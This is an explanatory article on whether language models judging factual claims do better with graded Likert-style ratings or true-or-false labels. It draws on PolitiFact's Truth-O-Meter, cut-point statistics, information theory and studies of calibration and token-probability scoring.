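# Likert-scale ratings versus true-or-false labels when language models judge uncertain claims

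## What is a language model asked to do when it judges a claim?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People also use the models to judge claims, meaning statements they want assessed. A newsroom may want a first check on a politician's statement, or a research group may have ten thousand statements to sort and nobody to read them. The user gives the model a claim, with or without evidence, and asks for a verdict.

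Whoever writes the request chooses the form of the verdict. A binary label offers two options, such as "true" and "false". A graded rating offers three or more options in order, most often on a scale of 5 or 7 points with words at the ends or at every point. Many people call any such scale a Likert scale, after the psychologist Rensis Likert. The choice matters most for claims that are partly right, vague or poorly documented, because only a graded rating can reflect these problems, though the number alone does not show which of them a claim has.

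### One claim in five formats

The claim "Eating carrots improves your eyesight" is partly correct. The ophthalmologist Jill Koury explains in Duke Health's *Myth or Fact* that good vision depends on vitamin A, which carrots supply. When a person lacks the vitamin for too long, parts of the light-sensing cells in the eye deteriorate, and restoring the vitamin helps restore sight. Adding carrots to a normal diet is unlikely to help, so the claim is true for people who lack vitamin A and probably false for everyone else. A language model might judge it as follows in five common formats.

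| Format | What the prompt asks | A defensible answer |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | Is the claim true or false? | "False", though "true" has a case |
| True, false or not enough information | Is the claim true or false, or is there too little to go on? | "False" |
| Five-point truth scale | Where does the claim fall, from 1 (false) to 5 (true)? | 2 or 3 |
| Five-point agreement scale | How far do you agree, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree)? | 2 or 3 |
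| Confidence from 0 to 100 | How probable is it that the claim is true? | Near 0 on a strict reading, near 100 on a loose one |

If a model can only answer "true" or "false" to the claim that carrots improve eyesight, it can defend "false" because eating more carrots doesn't improve a well-fed person's sight, or "true" because the link between carrots and sight is real. Either label is the same one the model would give a claim without these complications.

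A "not enough information" option does not solve this, because ophthalmologists know a good deal about vitamin A. Labels of this type, often "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence", are common in automated fact-checking (Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*). They do not form a graded scale, because "not enough evidence" is not a midpoint between the other two.

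The five-point truth scale fits the carrot claim best because a rating of 2 or 3 means the claim is partly right. The agreement scale looks almost identical, but a rating of "disagree" could mean that the claim is mostly wrong, probably wrong, or poor advice.

A confidence rating makes sense only once it is clear what "true" would mean for the claim. If the claim means that carrots sharpen the sight of anyone who eats them, a well-informed judge should answer close to 0. If it means that carrots can help somebody, the answer should be close to 100. An answer of 40 might express doubt about which reading the speaker intended, or it might be a degree of truth written as a probability. The two are easy to confuse because people use the same range for both. In *How Many Truth Levels?*, Roitero, Demartini and colleagues asked online workers to score the truthfulness of political statements from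 0 to 100, and a 50 on that scale means middling truthfulness, not a 50% chance that the statement is true.

### What Likert measured

Likert introduced his method in *A Technique for the Measurement of Attitudes* (1932) to measure people's attitudes on subjects such as international relations and race. Louis Thurstone's method, the leading one at the time, required a panel of judges to sort statements by how favourable they were before anyone could use them in a questionnaire. Likert did without the panel. He gave students a list of statements on one subject, with five possible responses from "strongly approve" through "undecided" to "strongly disapprove". He numbered the responses 1 to 5, reversed the numbering for statements that leaned the other way, and added up each student's numbers to measure their attitude.

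Little of Likert's original method applies when a language model rates a claim from 1 to 5. A fact-checking score should describe the claim and can be wrong, whereas Likert's score described the person answering, and no response was correct. Likert also added up responses to many statements, so a quirk in one answer mattered little, while a model's rating of a claim is usually one answer to one question. The term is now used more loosely. For example, *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) uses "Likert-type" for 1-to-5 scales on which language models score how toxic a text is, although that task has no statement to agree or disagree with.

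The same paper treats these scales as ordinal, meaning that the points are in order but, unlike degrees on a thermometer, may not be evenly spaced. A claim might drop from "true" to "mostly true" because it needs a small clarification, and from "half true" to "mostly false" because it ignores something critical. There is no reason to expect those two steps to be the same size. Averaging a 1 and a 5 to get a 3 assumes equal steps, and it gives one true claim and one false claim the same average as two half-true claims.

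### Truth, confidence and evidence

A number on any of these scales may represent the degree of truth, meaning how much of the claim is correct; confidence, meaning the probability the model assigns to the claim being true or to its own answer being right; or evidence strength, meaning how well the claim is supported, whether or not it turns out to be true.

Confidence in a claim, the strength of the evidence for it, and its degree of truth can be very different. Suppose a lottery sold a million tickets and drew one winner last night, and nobody has looked up the result. Someone claims that ticket 604,113 lost. Confidence in the claim should be 99.9999 percent. That confidence comes entirely from the odds, and there is no evidence about this particular ticket, so a newspaper would be overreaching if it printed the claim as an established fact. The claim's degree of truth is either one or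 zero, and it is zero if the ticket won.

The carrot claim is the opposite case, with strong evidence but only a middling degree of truth. A model's confidence also depends on what it is judging. It could reasonably put 5 percent on the claim being true as worded and 95 percent on "partly true" being the right verdict. If a prompt asks only for "a rating from 1 to 5", the model could rate the strength of the evidence, the degree of truth, or its confidence in either of those judgments.

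### PolitiFact's six labels

Journalists were giving graded verdicts on claims long before language models did. The best-known scale is the Truth-O-Meter of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation that a Florida newspaper founded in 2007. PolitiFact was still using it for the 2026 midterm elections (Sanders, 2026, *PolitiFact announces national partner network to cover critical midterm races*). In the meter's first weeks, PolitiFact's founding editor, Bill Adair, explained that it was graded because, especially in politics, "truth is not black and white" (Adair, 2007, *Behind the Meter*). The definitions below follow *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013).

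| Label | Definition |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but "needs clarification or additional information" |
| Half True | Partially accurate, but with important details missing or things taken out of context |
| Mostly False | Has some truth in it, but leaves aside "critical facts that would give a different impression" |
| False | Not accurate |
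| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and "makes a ridiculous claim" |

"Eating carrots improves your eyesight" could be rated Half True or Mostly False, and a case from 2016 supports Mostly False. The US labor secretary, Thomas Perez, had said of Donald Trump's products, "They're all made in China." Many were, including ties, shirts and lamps, but others came from elsewhere. *How does PolitiFact Georgia's Truth-O-Meter work?* in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that PolitiFact rated his claim Mostly False. The carrot claim has much the same flaw, because it states without limits something that is true in some cases.

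PolitiFact can also rate a claim Half True for different reasons. The claim may be accurate but misleading for lack of context, or it may combine a true assertion with a false one, in which case PolitiFact considers the parts before rating the whole. The 2007 definition of Half True covered only the first case, since it began "The statement is accurate but". The 2013 version has "partially accurate" instead.

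A label's name also affects how people interpret it, whatever its definition. Until 2011 PolitiFact used "Barely True" for what is now Mostly False. Readers placed the label higher on the scale than the editors did, and many complained that the name put too much weight on "true" for statements with little truth in them. When PolitiFact proposed a change, at least 95 percent of the thousands of messages it received were in favour. *A change in the meter* (Adair, 2011) announced the new name and kept the definition word for word.

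PolitiFact's two lowest ratings, False and Pants on Fire, differ in how ridiculous a statement is, not in how accurate it is. Sahitaj and colleagues therefore merged them when they used PolitiFact's verdicts to test language models.

PolitiFact's ratings also depend on the strength of the evidence. PolitiFact puts the burden of proof on the speaker and rules on the information available when the statement was made. In 2012 Senator Harry Reid said that someone had told him Mitt Romney paid no taxes for ten years. Nieman Lab observed that without evidence nobody could know whether Romney had paid, yet PolitiFact rated the claim Pants on Fire. The very low rating makes sense as a judgment of the evidence, but as a judgment of how true the claim was, it went beyond what anyone knew. Training a model on such verdicts, or scoring it against them, therefore mixes strength of evidence with degree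 of truth.

At PolitiFact, a reporter proposes a rating and three editors vote on it, and two votes are enough to decide. According to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings* (2019), they first discuss whether the statement is literally true, whether it can be read another way, whether the speaker gave evidence, and how PolitiFact handled similar statements before. In Reporters' Lab's *PolitiFact at 15* (2022), Adair concedes that reducing a complex check to Half True is subjective, but defends it as a service to people who will not read a thousand words. The British fact-checker Full Fact instead publishes its reasoning and assigns no rating.

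### How a model arrives at a verdict

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose that after the carrot claim and the words "Answer true or false", the model gives "False" a probability of 0.6 and "True" 0.4. Software that always picks the most likely token will print "False" every time, while software that picks at random in proportion to the probabilities will print "True" in about four runs out of ten. If the prompt asks for a rating on a five-point scale, the model spreads the probability over "1" to "5" instead.

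In practice, the prompt contains more than the claim. Sahitaj and colleagues gave models from Meta's Llama 3 series the speaker, the context, the claim and, in some runs, snippets from a web search. They asked for a step-by-step analysis, then a verdict, then a short explanation, and their software restricted the verdict to a fixed list of labels. Because the analysis comes first, it is part of the text the model is continuing when it produces the verdict. The verdict token can then have a probability close to 1, even if a second run would have produced a different analysis and a different label.

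A token probability therefore measures how likely the model is to produce a given piece of text next. Researchers test in several ways whether it also provides information about the claim.

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its judgements are right. For example, about 70 in 100 of the claims to which it assigns a 70 percent probability are true. Measures such as expected calibration error summarize any mismatch in one number. Calibration is harder to test on a Likert-style scale than on a scale from 0 to 100, because a rating of 4 out of 5 has no frequency to match until someone decides what probability it stands for.

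Discrimination is how well a score separates true claims from false ones. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it suits ordinal ratings. It is also independent of calibration. If half the claims in a set are true, a model that answers 50 percent for every claim is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Answering 56 percent for every true claim and 55 percent for every false one would give perfect discrimination, though the percentages would be badly calibrated.

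Reliability is how much judgements of the same item agree across runs, prompts, models or raters. It does not guarantee accuracy, since a model that answers "false" to everything is perfectly consistent. Raters who disagree can still produce an informative average. Roitero and colleagues had ten workers score each of 60 statements from 0 to 100. Experts had already sorted the statements into PolitiFact's six labels. The workers agreed only weakly with one another, but the median of the statements' average scores rose at every step from the lowest label to the highest. The test was small, with only ten statements per label.

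The choice of scale can make a language model's ratings less reliable. Jo and colleagues had five recent models score news sentences, film reviews and online comments for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity. The models scored the same texts on 16 scales, which differed in the number of points, the use of negative numbers, and whether fractions were allowed. Changing one of these features moved the score by about a tenth of the scale's length on average, and moved about 20 percent of texts to a different third of the scale. Ratings of claims may be more stable, since many claims have a factually correct answer. The facts constrain the rating less when a claim is partly right, because how much credit it deserves is a matter of judgement.

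## Why might a graded scale say more than true or false?

A binary label leaves out at least four reasons a claim can fall between true and false: part of the claim may be wrong, its wording may allow several readings, the evidence may be thin or mixed, or the model may not know.

### Four claims that are hard to call true or false

"Canberra is the capital and largest city of Australia" is partly wrong. Canberra is the capital, but Sydney is the largest city. A strict judge will give it the same label, "false", as "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand".

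Ambiguous wording can be hard to notice. *AMBIFC* (Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues, 2024) discusses the claim that it is illegal in Illinois to record a conversation. The claim looks clear until one reads the evidence, which shows that it is true only when the recording is made without the consent of all parties, a condition the claim doesn't mention.

Harry Reid's claim about Mitt Romney's taxes had thin evidence, but evidence can also be plentiful and mixed. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gives the example "face masks cause hypoxia" (a shortage of oxygen in the body). The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. A panel of three language models read both parts and answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96, although "conflicting" was an option.

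A model may be uncertain because it lacks knowledge. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) includes the claim "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A map shows that this is false, but a model that never came across Bissau in its training has no basis for judging it. This uncertainty comes from the model, whereas the problem with the Canberra and Illinois claims is in the claims themselves.

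### The cut-point model

*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) explains a standard statistical model of how an opinion becomes one of a few fixed answers on a questionnaire. The model assumes that an unobservable score on a continuous line lies behind each answer. Cut points divide the line into intervals, and the answer depends on which interval the score falls in. A scale with k points needs k − 1 cut points, so a true-or-false label needs one and a five-point scale needs four. The intervals can differ in length, so the model allows for uneven steps on an ordinal scale.

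Suppose claims are scored from 0 (wholly false) to 100 (wholly true). A true-or-false label divides that range at 50, and a five-point scale divides it at 10, 40, 60 and 90. Three claims with invented scores would be labeled as follows.

| Claim | Underlying score | Binary label | Five-point rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of New Zealand | 2 | False | 1 |
| Canberra is the capital and largest city of Australia | 48 | False | 3 |
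| Eating carrots improves your eyesight | 52 | True | 3 |

The two Canberra claims are 46 points apart but get the same binary label, while the carrot claim is only 4 points from the second Canberra claim and gets the opposite label. The five-point scale avoids both problems in this example. It also has cutoffs, so a claim at 59 gets a 3 and a claim at 61 gets a 4, but a small error near a cutoff moves the rating by one step instead of reversing the verdict.

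Dividing any continuous measurement into classes causes the same loss. In cancer research, *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* warns that this discards information, and that using only two classes discards the most.

Researchers can also work backwards from ratings to cut points. If F(c) is the share of underlying scores below a cut point c, the probability of rating k is F(c_k) − F(c_{k−1}). Researchers conventionally assume the scores follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In Syiem and Velloso's example, 10 percent of ratings are 1s, so the first cut point is −1.28, which has 10 percent of the curve below it. Another 15 percent of ratings are 2s, so the second cut point is −0.67, which has 25 percent of the curve below it. In practice, software estimates the cut points together with the other quantities the researchers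 are studying.

Each judge can have its own cut points. *AGORA* (2026), a method for combining the ratings of several language models, estimates a separate set for every model. A lenient model has low cut points, so an item it rates 4 may be worse than an item another model rates 4. Some models also leave part of the scale unused. If a model answers only 3, 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, researchers can estimate just two of its four cut points (*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, 2026).

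The cut-point model also limits the case for grading, because the loss of information comes from taking a single answer. If a language model's impression of a claim varied from run to run, with a standard deviation of 10 points around the underlying score, it would call the claim at 48 "true" in about 42 runs out of 100 and the claim at 2 "true" in practically none. The share of "true" answers would then separate the two claims well, even though each answer is binary. The probability that a model gives to the word "True" can also separate them, in one run, if it behaves like that share.

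### One bit against 2.3

Information theory uses bits to measure how much information an answer carries. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An answer carries at most −Σ p log₂ p bits, where p is the share of each option and the sum runs over all options. This limit is highest when all options are equally likely, so a true-or-false label can carry at most 1 bit and a five-point rating can carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

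Labels carry the most information when a judge uses every option equally often. If a model answers "false" to 90 percent of claims, its labels carry at most 0.47 bits each. If a model using a five-point scale rates 50 percent of claims as 4, 30 percent as 5 and 20 percent as 3, its ratings carry at most about 1.5 bits each.

*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) measured how evenly models spread their answers. Three models judged the same 15,406 responses to users' instructions, once as "accept" or "reject", once from 1 to 5 and once from 0 to 100. The table shows how many equally used options would carry as much information as the models' answers, and gives the same amount in bits.

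| Format | Options offered | Options in effect | Bits used | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 2 | 1.9 to 2.0 | 0.9 to 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 to 5 | 5 | 3.8 to 4.4 | 1.9 to 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 0 to 100 | 101 | 9 to 12 | 3.2 to 3.6 | 6.7 |

On the scale from 0 to 100, between 75 and almost 100 percent of each model's scores were multiples of five. The five-point scale came much closer to the maximum information it could carry, and it carried about twice as much as the binary verdict. This helped when the researchers wanted to pick the best of about four responses to the same instruction. Responses tied for the top score in 77 to 78 percent of cases with binary verdicts, compared with 60 to 66 percent with ratings from 1 to 5.

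These figures measure how varied the answers were, and varied answers can still be wrong. A model that chose among the five ratings at random, with equal probability, would use all 2.32 bits, but its ratings would reveal nothing about the claims. One of the three models, Nemotron, used the five-point scale about as evenly as the others, yet its ratings agreed least with the reference scores, which came from GPT-4. The marketing scholar Eli Cox described a similar trade-off for human raters. As summarized in *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale*, he held that two or three options convey too little information, but that extra options add only noise if people can't use them properly.

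Ratings of responses to instructions may also spread across the scale more easily than ratings of claims. If most claims in a set are plainly true or plainly false, an accurate judge will mostly answer 1 or 5, and the scale will give little more information than a binary label.

### What binary judges do with mixed cases

Claims that are neither clearly true nor clearly false matter more, and a binary label for them can depend heavily on who is judging, as a study of chatbots' answers about human rights shows. For *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,124 questions about the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and put them to ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Fanar, a Qatari model. Two of the researchers, with backgrounds in human rights, political science and ethics, labelled the 4,496 answers. They called an answer "partially aligned" if it had elements of both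 alignment and misalignment, for instance if it affirmed a right but supported a policy that undermines it. They gave this label to Fanar's answer that police should patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily on the basis of crime statistics but must avoid racial profiling.

Raad and colleagues then had models from the same four families judge answers as either "aligned" or "misaligned". On answers that the researchers had placed clearly on one side, the ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok judges performed similarly well, scoring 0.88 to 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The judges differed on the partially aligned answers. For 711 of these, the researchers computed an Alignment Leniency Score, the percentage a judge called aligned minus the percentage it called misaligned. A judge that splits the cases evenly scores 0, and one that calls all of them aligned scores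 +100.

| Judge | Share called aligned | Leniency score | Score after four worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 38% | −24.6 | −17.9 |
| Gemini | 45% | −10.0 | −6.6 |
| Grok | 53% | +5.8 | +17.3 |
| Fanar | 91% | +81.6 | +52.2 |

All four judges had the same instructions. Adding four worked examples to the prompt changed the scores but left the judges in the same order. Under the cut-point model, each judge put its single cut point in a different place, so middling answers received different labels from different judges. A user who saw only the labels could not tell that the verdict on such an answer depended so heavily on the choice of judge. Fanar's score needs some caution because its safety filter refused about a third of the requests in the main test, disproportionately those with misaligned answers.

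The items were answers about rights, and whether an answer respects a right is more a question of principle than of fact. There is no equivalent leniency score for factual claims yet. But half-true claims share the feature that produced the split, because neither binary label is correct for them.

A model given a long rating scale may not use its full range. In UDHRBench, the judges gave each answer a rating from 1 to 9 alongside the label. Without worked examples, the Grok and Gemini ratings clustered at 1 and Fanar's at 3, though some clustering is natural because most of the answers were clear cases.

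Removing a middle option after the verdicts are in can be as arbitrary as never offering one. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) had models judge how well AI agents had used software tools, with verdicts of 0, 0.5 or 1. When the researchers converted each 0.5 to a 0 or a 1, the new ranking of the judges was almost uncorrelated with the old one (rank correlation 0.03). Part of the change came from the conversion rule, which counted every 0.5 as correct. Judges that frequently gave 0.5 gained the most, up to 13 percentage points.

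### Hedged and ambiguous claims

A speaker can also move a claim towards the middle by hedging it. In *On Fact and Frequency*, van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) started with 211 false statements about the climate and kept those that a model correctly called false. They reworded each one in six ways, for instance with "may", as a question, or as something that people believe. They tested GPT-4o-mini and small versions of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V2. Each model judged every statement five times, and the majority answer counted.

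Rewording the statements changed about 25 percent of the verdicts from false to not-false. Most kinds of rewording had similar effects, but phrases such as "it is believed" changed about half of the verdicts. Verdicts were also slightly more likely to change for statements that the model estimated people make often.

Many of these changes may have been correct. "Some people believe the earth is flat" is a true statement about people's beliefs, and a question is neither true nor false. The researchers therefore did not assume a right answer for the hedged versions. They also counted every reply other than "false" as not-false, including replies that only repeated the statement. Because they kept only statements that a model had already called false, the verdicts could change in only one direction. The experiment does show that hedging can reverse a binary verdict even though the underlying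 claim is still false. It did not include a graded scale, so it does not show whether models would have rated the hedged claims near the middle of one.

To build AmbiFC, the collection with the Illinois claim, Glockner and colleagues turned real yes-or-no questions into more than 10,000 claims and asked crowdworkers whether Wikipedia passages supported each claim, refuted it or did neither. Passages with relevant evidence received at least five votes. One claim was "Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK". According to the passage, the coins match British ones in weight, size and metal and sometimes circulate in Britain. Two workers chose "refuted", one "supported" and four "neutral". The right answer depends on whether "can" means that a shop might take the coins or that the law allows it.

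Two findings suggest that such disagreement is more than carelessness. Agreement was much lower on passages where at least one worker had marked a judgement as uncertain. It was 0.21 on those passages and 0.55 on the others, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, counting only passages with five or more votes. Workers who gave the same verdict also tended to rely on the same sentences, which fits the idea that each verdict went with a particular reading. Vague terms and claims broader than their evidence were among the features associated with the most disagreement.

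For the uncertain passages, a single label would have matched only 67 percent of the workers' votes. Glockner and colleagues therefore trained models to predict how the votes divide, for example 60 percent "supported" and 40 percent "refuted". This split preserves more information than a single label, but it isn't a graded rating. An even split between "supported" and "refuted" would average to the middle of a five-point scale even if no worker thought the claim was half true.

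### The argument for a third truth state

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that judging whether a model holds a claim true requires three categories. A claim is true for a model if what the model has learned gives the claim enough support, false if its denial has enough support, and neither true nor false if neither has enough support. They mainly argue against the assumption that support for a claim and support for its denial always add up to 1. Under that assumption, little support for a claim means much support for its denial, so a model that has learned nothing about Bissau would still have to give more support to either a claim about the city or its denial.

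They tested the argument on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. For the third category they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so that no model could have learned anything about them. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes with only "true" and "false" classes often confidently assigned the invented statements to one of them. A three-way probe did much better, and the internal patterns it found for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites.

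The result comes from simple statements linking two things, such as a city and a country, and the invented names only approximate real ignorance. The Staakess statement could also be called false, because the city does not exist. Even so, the finding counts against a graded scale as well as a binary label, since both place verdicts on one line from false to true. A model might give support of 0.5 to both a claim and its denial when the case is balanced, or 0.05 to both when it is ignorant, but on a five-point truth scale both would probably become a 3.

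### One midpoint for four problems

The main objection to grading is that it can also merge all four kinds of claim. The Canberra claim, the Illinois claim, the mask claim and, for a model that knows nothing of Bissau, the Bissau claim could each get a 3 out of 5. The right response is to correct the second half of the Canberra claim, ask what the speaker of the Illinois claim meant about recording, report both parts of the evidence on masks, and look up Bissau. A user who sees only the 3 can't tell which of these to do unless models use the midpoint for only one purpose, and researchers have to test whether they do.

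A single confidence number cannot distinguish a verdict that is uncertain because evidence is missing from one that is uncertain because the evidence conflicts. Xu shows why this difference matters within a single category. Searching for more evidence may settle the verdict in the first case but may not help in the second.

Some researchers use separate labels for partial truth and for missing information. The prompt in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) uses PolitiFact's six labels for the degree of truth and adds a seventh, "not enough information", outside the scale. A general "unsure" option works less well. *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (2026) reports that models offered "yes", "no" and "unsure" sometimes answer "unsure" to everything, and that "unsure" doesn't distinguish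 a claim with almost full support from one with partial support.

Offering models a more precise label does not guarantee that they will use it. Xu tested 150 claims for which annotators had marked the evidence as conflicting. The prompt described the "conflicting" label in detail and gave three examples of its use, but four individual models still chose "supports" or "refutes" for 21 to 48 percent of the claims. When Xu asked two models in a fresh prompt whether the evidence had two sides, they recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where their verdicts had missed it.

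## How does a model's answer become a number or a verdict?

People who build claim-checking systems choose what to ask the model and, separately, how software should interpret the response. A true-or-false question can produce a graded score if the software reads the probability the model assigns to "True" instead of the word it outputs. A rating from 1 to 5 can become a binary verdict if, for example, only a 4 or 5 counts as true.

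One example is the claim that it is illegal in Illinois to record a conversation, which is true only when not everyone has consented. The probabilities given for it below are invented.

### The written answer

The simplest method is to take the word or digit that the model prints. Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 0.72 and "False" 0.08. Software that picks the most likely token prints "True", as it would if the probability were 0.99. If the prompt instead asks for a rating from 1 to 5, and the model gives those ratings probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25, the software prints 4 and omits the 25 percent chance of a 5.

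This loss matters most when a user compares two items. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models score pairs of responses from 1 to 9 and checked whether the response people preferred got the higher score. With printed scores, GPT-4o gave both responses the same score in 17 percent of pairs, and a small Llama model did so in 35 percent.

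A stated confidence, such as "85 out of 100", is also a written answer. The model produces the digits by predicting what text is likely to come next, so the number may not match the probability that the same model would assign to "True".

### The probability of "True"

The second method uses the token probabilities directly. The software divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of both options:

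P(True) = 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90

The remaining 0.20 belongs to other tokens, some of which may express the same verdicts. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) therefore add up the probabilities of all the tokens that stand for each answer before dividing. If lowercase "true" had a probability of 0.05 and lowercase "false" had 0.07, the score would be 0.77 / 0.92, or about 0.84. They call the printed verdict a "one-bit degradation" of this score.

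The division can also hide a problem with the prompt. Probabilities of 0.009 and 0.001 also give 0.90, even though the model would almost certainly have written something else. Checking the total before trusting the ratio would catch this.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic made this method well known in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They showed models a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False", and read the probabilities of the two options. They tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On a mix of correct and randomly chosen wrong answers from a large collection of multiple-choice tests, the largest model was well calibrated but overconfident near 0 and 1.

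The models found it harder to judge answers they had written themselves. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. Twenty examples made it reasonably well calibrated. Showing a model five of its own attempts at a question before it judged one of them also helped, mainly when the answers were short. A model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were substantially more likely to be right than its answers overall, and the gap grew with model size.

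A proposed answer to a question is similar to a claim, so the method is easy to apply to claims. The calibration results apply less well to claims like the Illinois one, because the tests used trivia, arithmetic, code and similar tasks, where an answer is either right or wrong.

Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied models without the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The chat-trained versions they tried gave probabilities that were far too extreme. Dividing the log-odds by 2.5, an adjustment called temperature scaling, largely fixed this on three tests. This turns a P(True) of 0.90 (odds of 9 to 1) into about 0.71 (odds of about 2.4 to 1). The right divisor depends on the model, so users have to estimate it from claims whose truth they know.

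### The expected rating

The same idea applies to a graded scale. The expected rating multiplies each point by its probability and adds up the results:

1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.40 + 5 × 0.25 = 3.70

We can convert 3.70 to a score from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest point on the scale and dividing by the distance between the lowest and highest points: (3.70 − 1) / 4 = 0.675. Another option is to add the probabilities of the points that count as true. If those are 4 and 5, the result is 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

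The expected rating assumes that the points on the scale are equally spaced, which is doubtful for ordinal ratings. The probability of "4 or more" depends only on the order of the points, but someone has to choose 4 as the cutoff. Neither figure can be compared with the 0.90 from the true-or-false question, because the ratings describe how true the claim is, not how likely it is to be true.

An average also doesn't show the shape of the distribution. A model that assigned a probability of 0.325 to "1" and 0.675 to "5" would have an expected rating of 3.70 too, although it would never rate the claim 4.

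Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, shows how to compute the expected rating. The prompt asked models from the Qwen2.5 family to rate news summaries with a single digit. Without generating any text, the software read the probabilities of "1" to "5" at the place where the answer would start and rescaled them to add up to 1. Before rescaling, the five digits always held at least 99.97 percent of the probability, so the models were very unlikely to answer with anything else.

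Narayanan's main finding was that the models agreed with expert raters but hardly at all with crowdworkers, and this held when she used the most likely digit instead. The method matters more for close comparisons. Wang and colleagues found the expected score more accurate than the printed score in 92 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and test set. When GPT-4o's printed scores were tied, the better response still had the higher expected score 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

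Asking a model to explain itself first can undo this advantage. In the same experiments, a short explanation before the score cut the spread of GPT-4o's probabilities on one test set from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale's length, because the model had already written out one line of argument. Expected scores were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 cases. On one test set, adding an explanation lowered the small Llama model's accuracy from 79.3 to 72.7 percent. The models were judging the quality of text, and they may still need to reason first about claims they can only check by working through several documents.

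When a model writes out its reasoning, the software must also find the right digit, since the text may include others, as in "Step 2". In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of models that judge images and text, the software took the first digit from 1 to 5 after the label "Score:". A manual check of 300 outputs found no errors.

### The share of repeated runs

Software can also ask the model the same question many times, choosing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and use the fraction of "True" verdicts as the score. If nine out of ten runs end in "True", the score is 0.9. A majority vote discards the size of the majority, so 5–0 and 3–2 splits produce the same verdict.

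When a model answers immediately, the share of "True" answers over repeated runs slowly approaches the normalised P(True). If that probability is 0.90, the standard error of the share over n runs is √(0.90 × 0.10 / n), which is 0.095 for 10 runs and 0.03 for 100. Reading the token probabilities gives the same information in one run.

When the model reasons before answering, the probability of the answer token reflects only the argument from that run. The share of runs giving each answer also reflects how often the model arrives at each argument, so the two methods differ. For a graded scale, the average rating over many runs corresponds to the expected rating calculated from token probabilities.

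### A rating for every label

Another approach is to have the model rate each possible verdict instead of the claim. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal, 2024) describes a fact-checker that does this, entered in AVeriTeC, a contest in which systems check real-world claims against documents from the web. The possible verdicts are "Supported", "Refuted", "Not Enough Evidence" and "Conflicting Evidence/Cherrypicking".

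For each claim, the system picked ten relevant passages from about a thousand documents and gave them to GPT-4o in a single prompt. The model first wrote up to ten questions about the facts, with answers and sources. It then rated each of the four labels from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and finally named the most likely one.

The software used the softmax function to convert the ratings to numbers that add up to 1. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each rating, then divides each result by the sum of the results.

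| Label | Rating | e to the power of the rating | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 2 | 7.4 | 0.03 |
| Refuted | 5 | 148.4 | 0.68 |
| Conflicting Evidence/Cherrypicking | 4 | 54.6 | 0.25 |
| Not Enough Evidence | 2 | 7.4 | 0.03 |

Ullrich and colleagues wanted a number for every label so they could identify borderline claims and average the language model's output with another classifier's. They chose ratings from 1 to 5 because language models can easily produce a single digit but handle continuous numbers badly, partly due to the awkward way tokens split them. They also expected the models' training data to include many Likert scales.

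The system came third. It gave the right label with adequate evidence for 50.4 percent of the test claims, compared with 11 percent for the organisers' baseline. It is unclear how much the ratings contributed, because a simplified version without them scored 47 percent but also lacked two other features, one of which supplied worked examples similar to the claim. One reason for having numbers was to average them with a second classifier's output. This did not improve GPT-4o's accuracy of 72 percent on the development claims, but it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 64 to 68 percent when the model and the classifier had equal weight. The researchers left the second classifier out of their entry.

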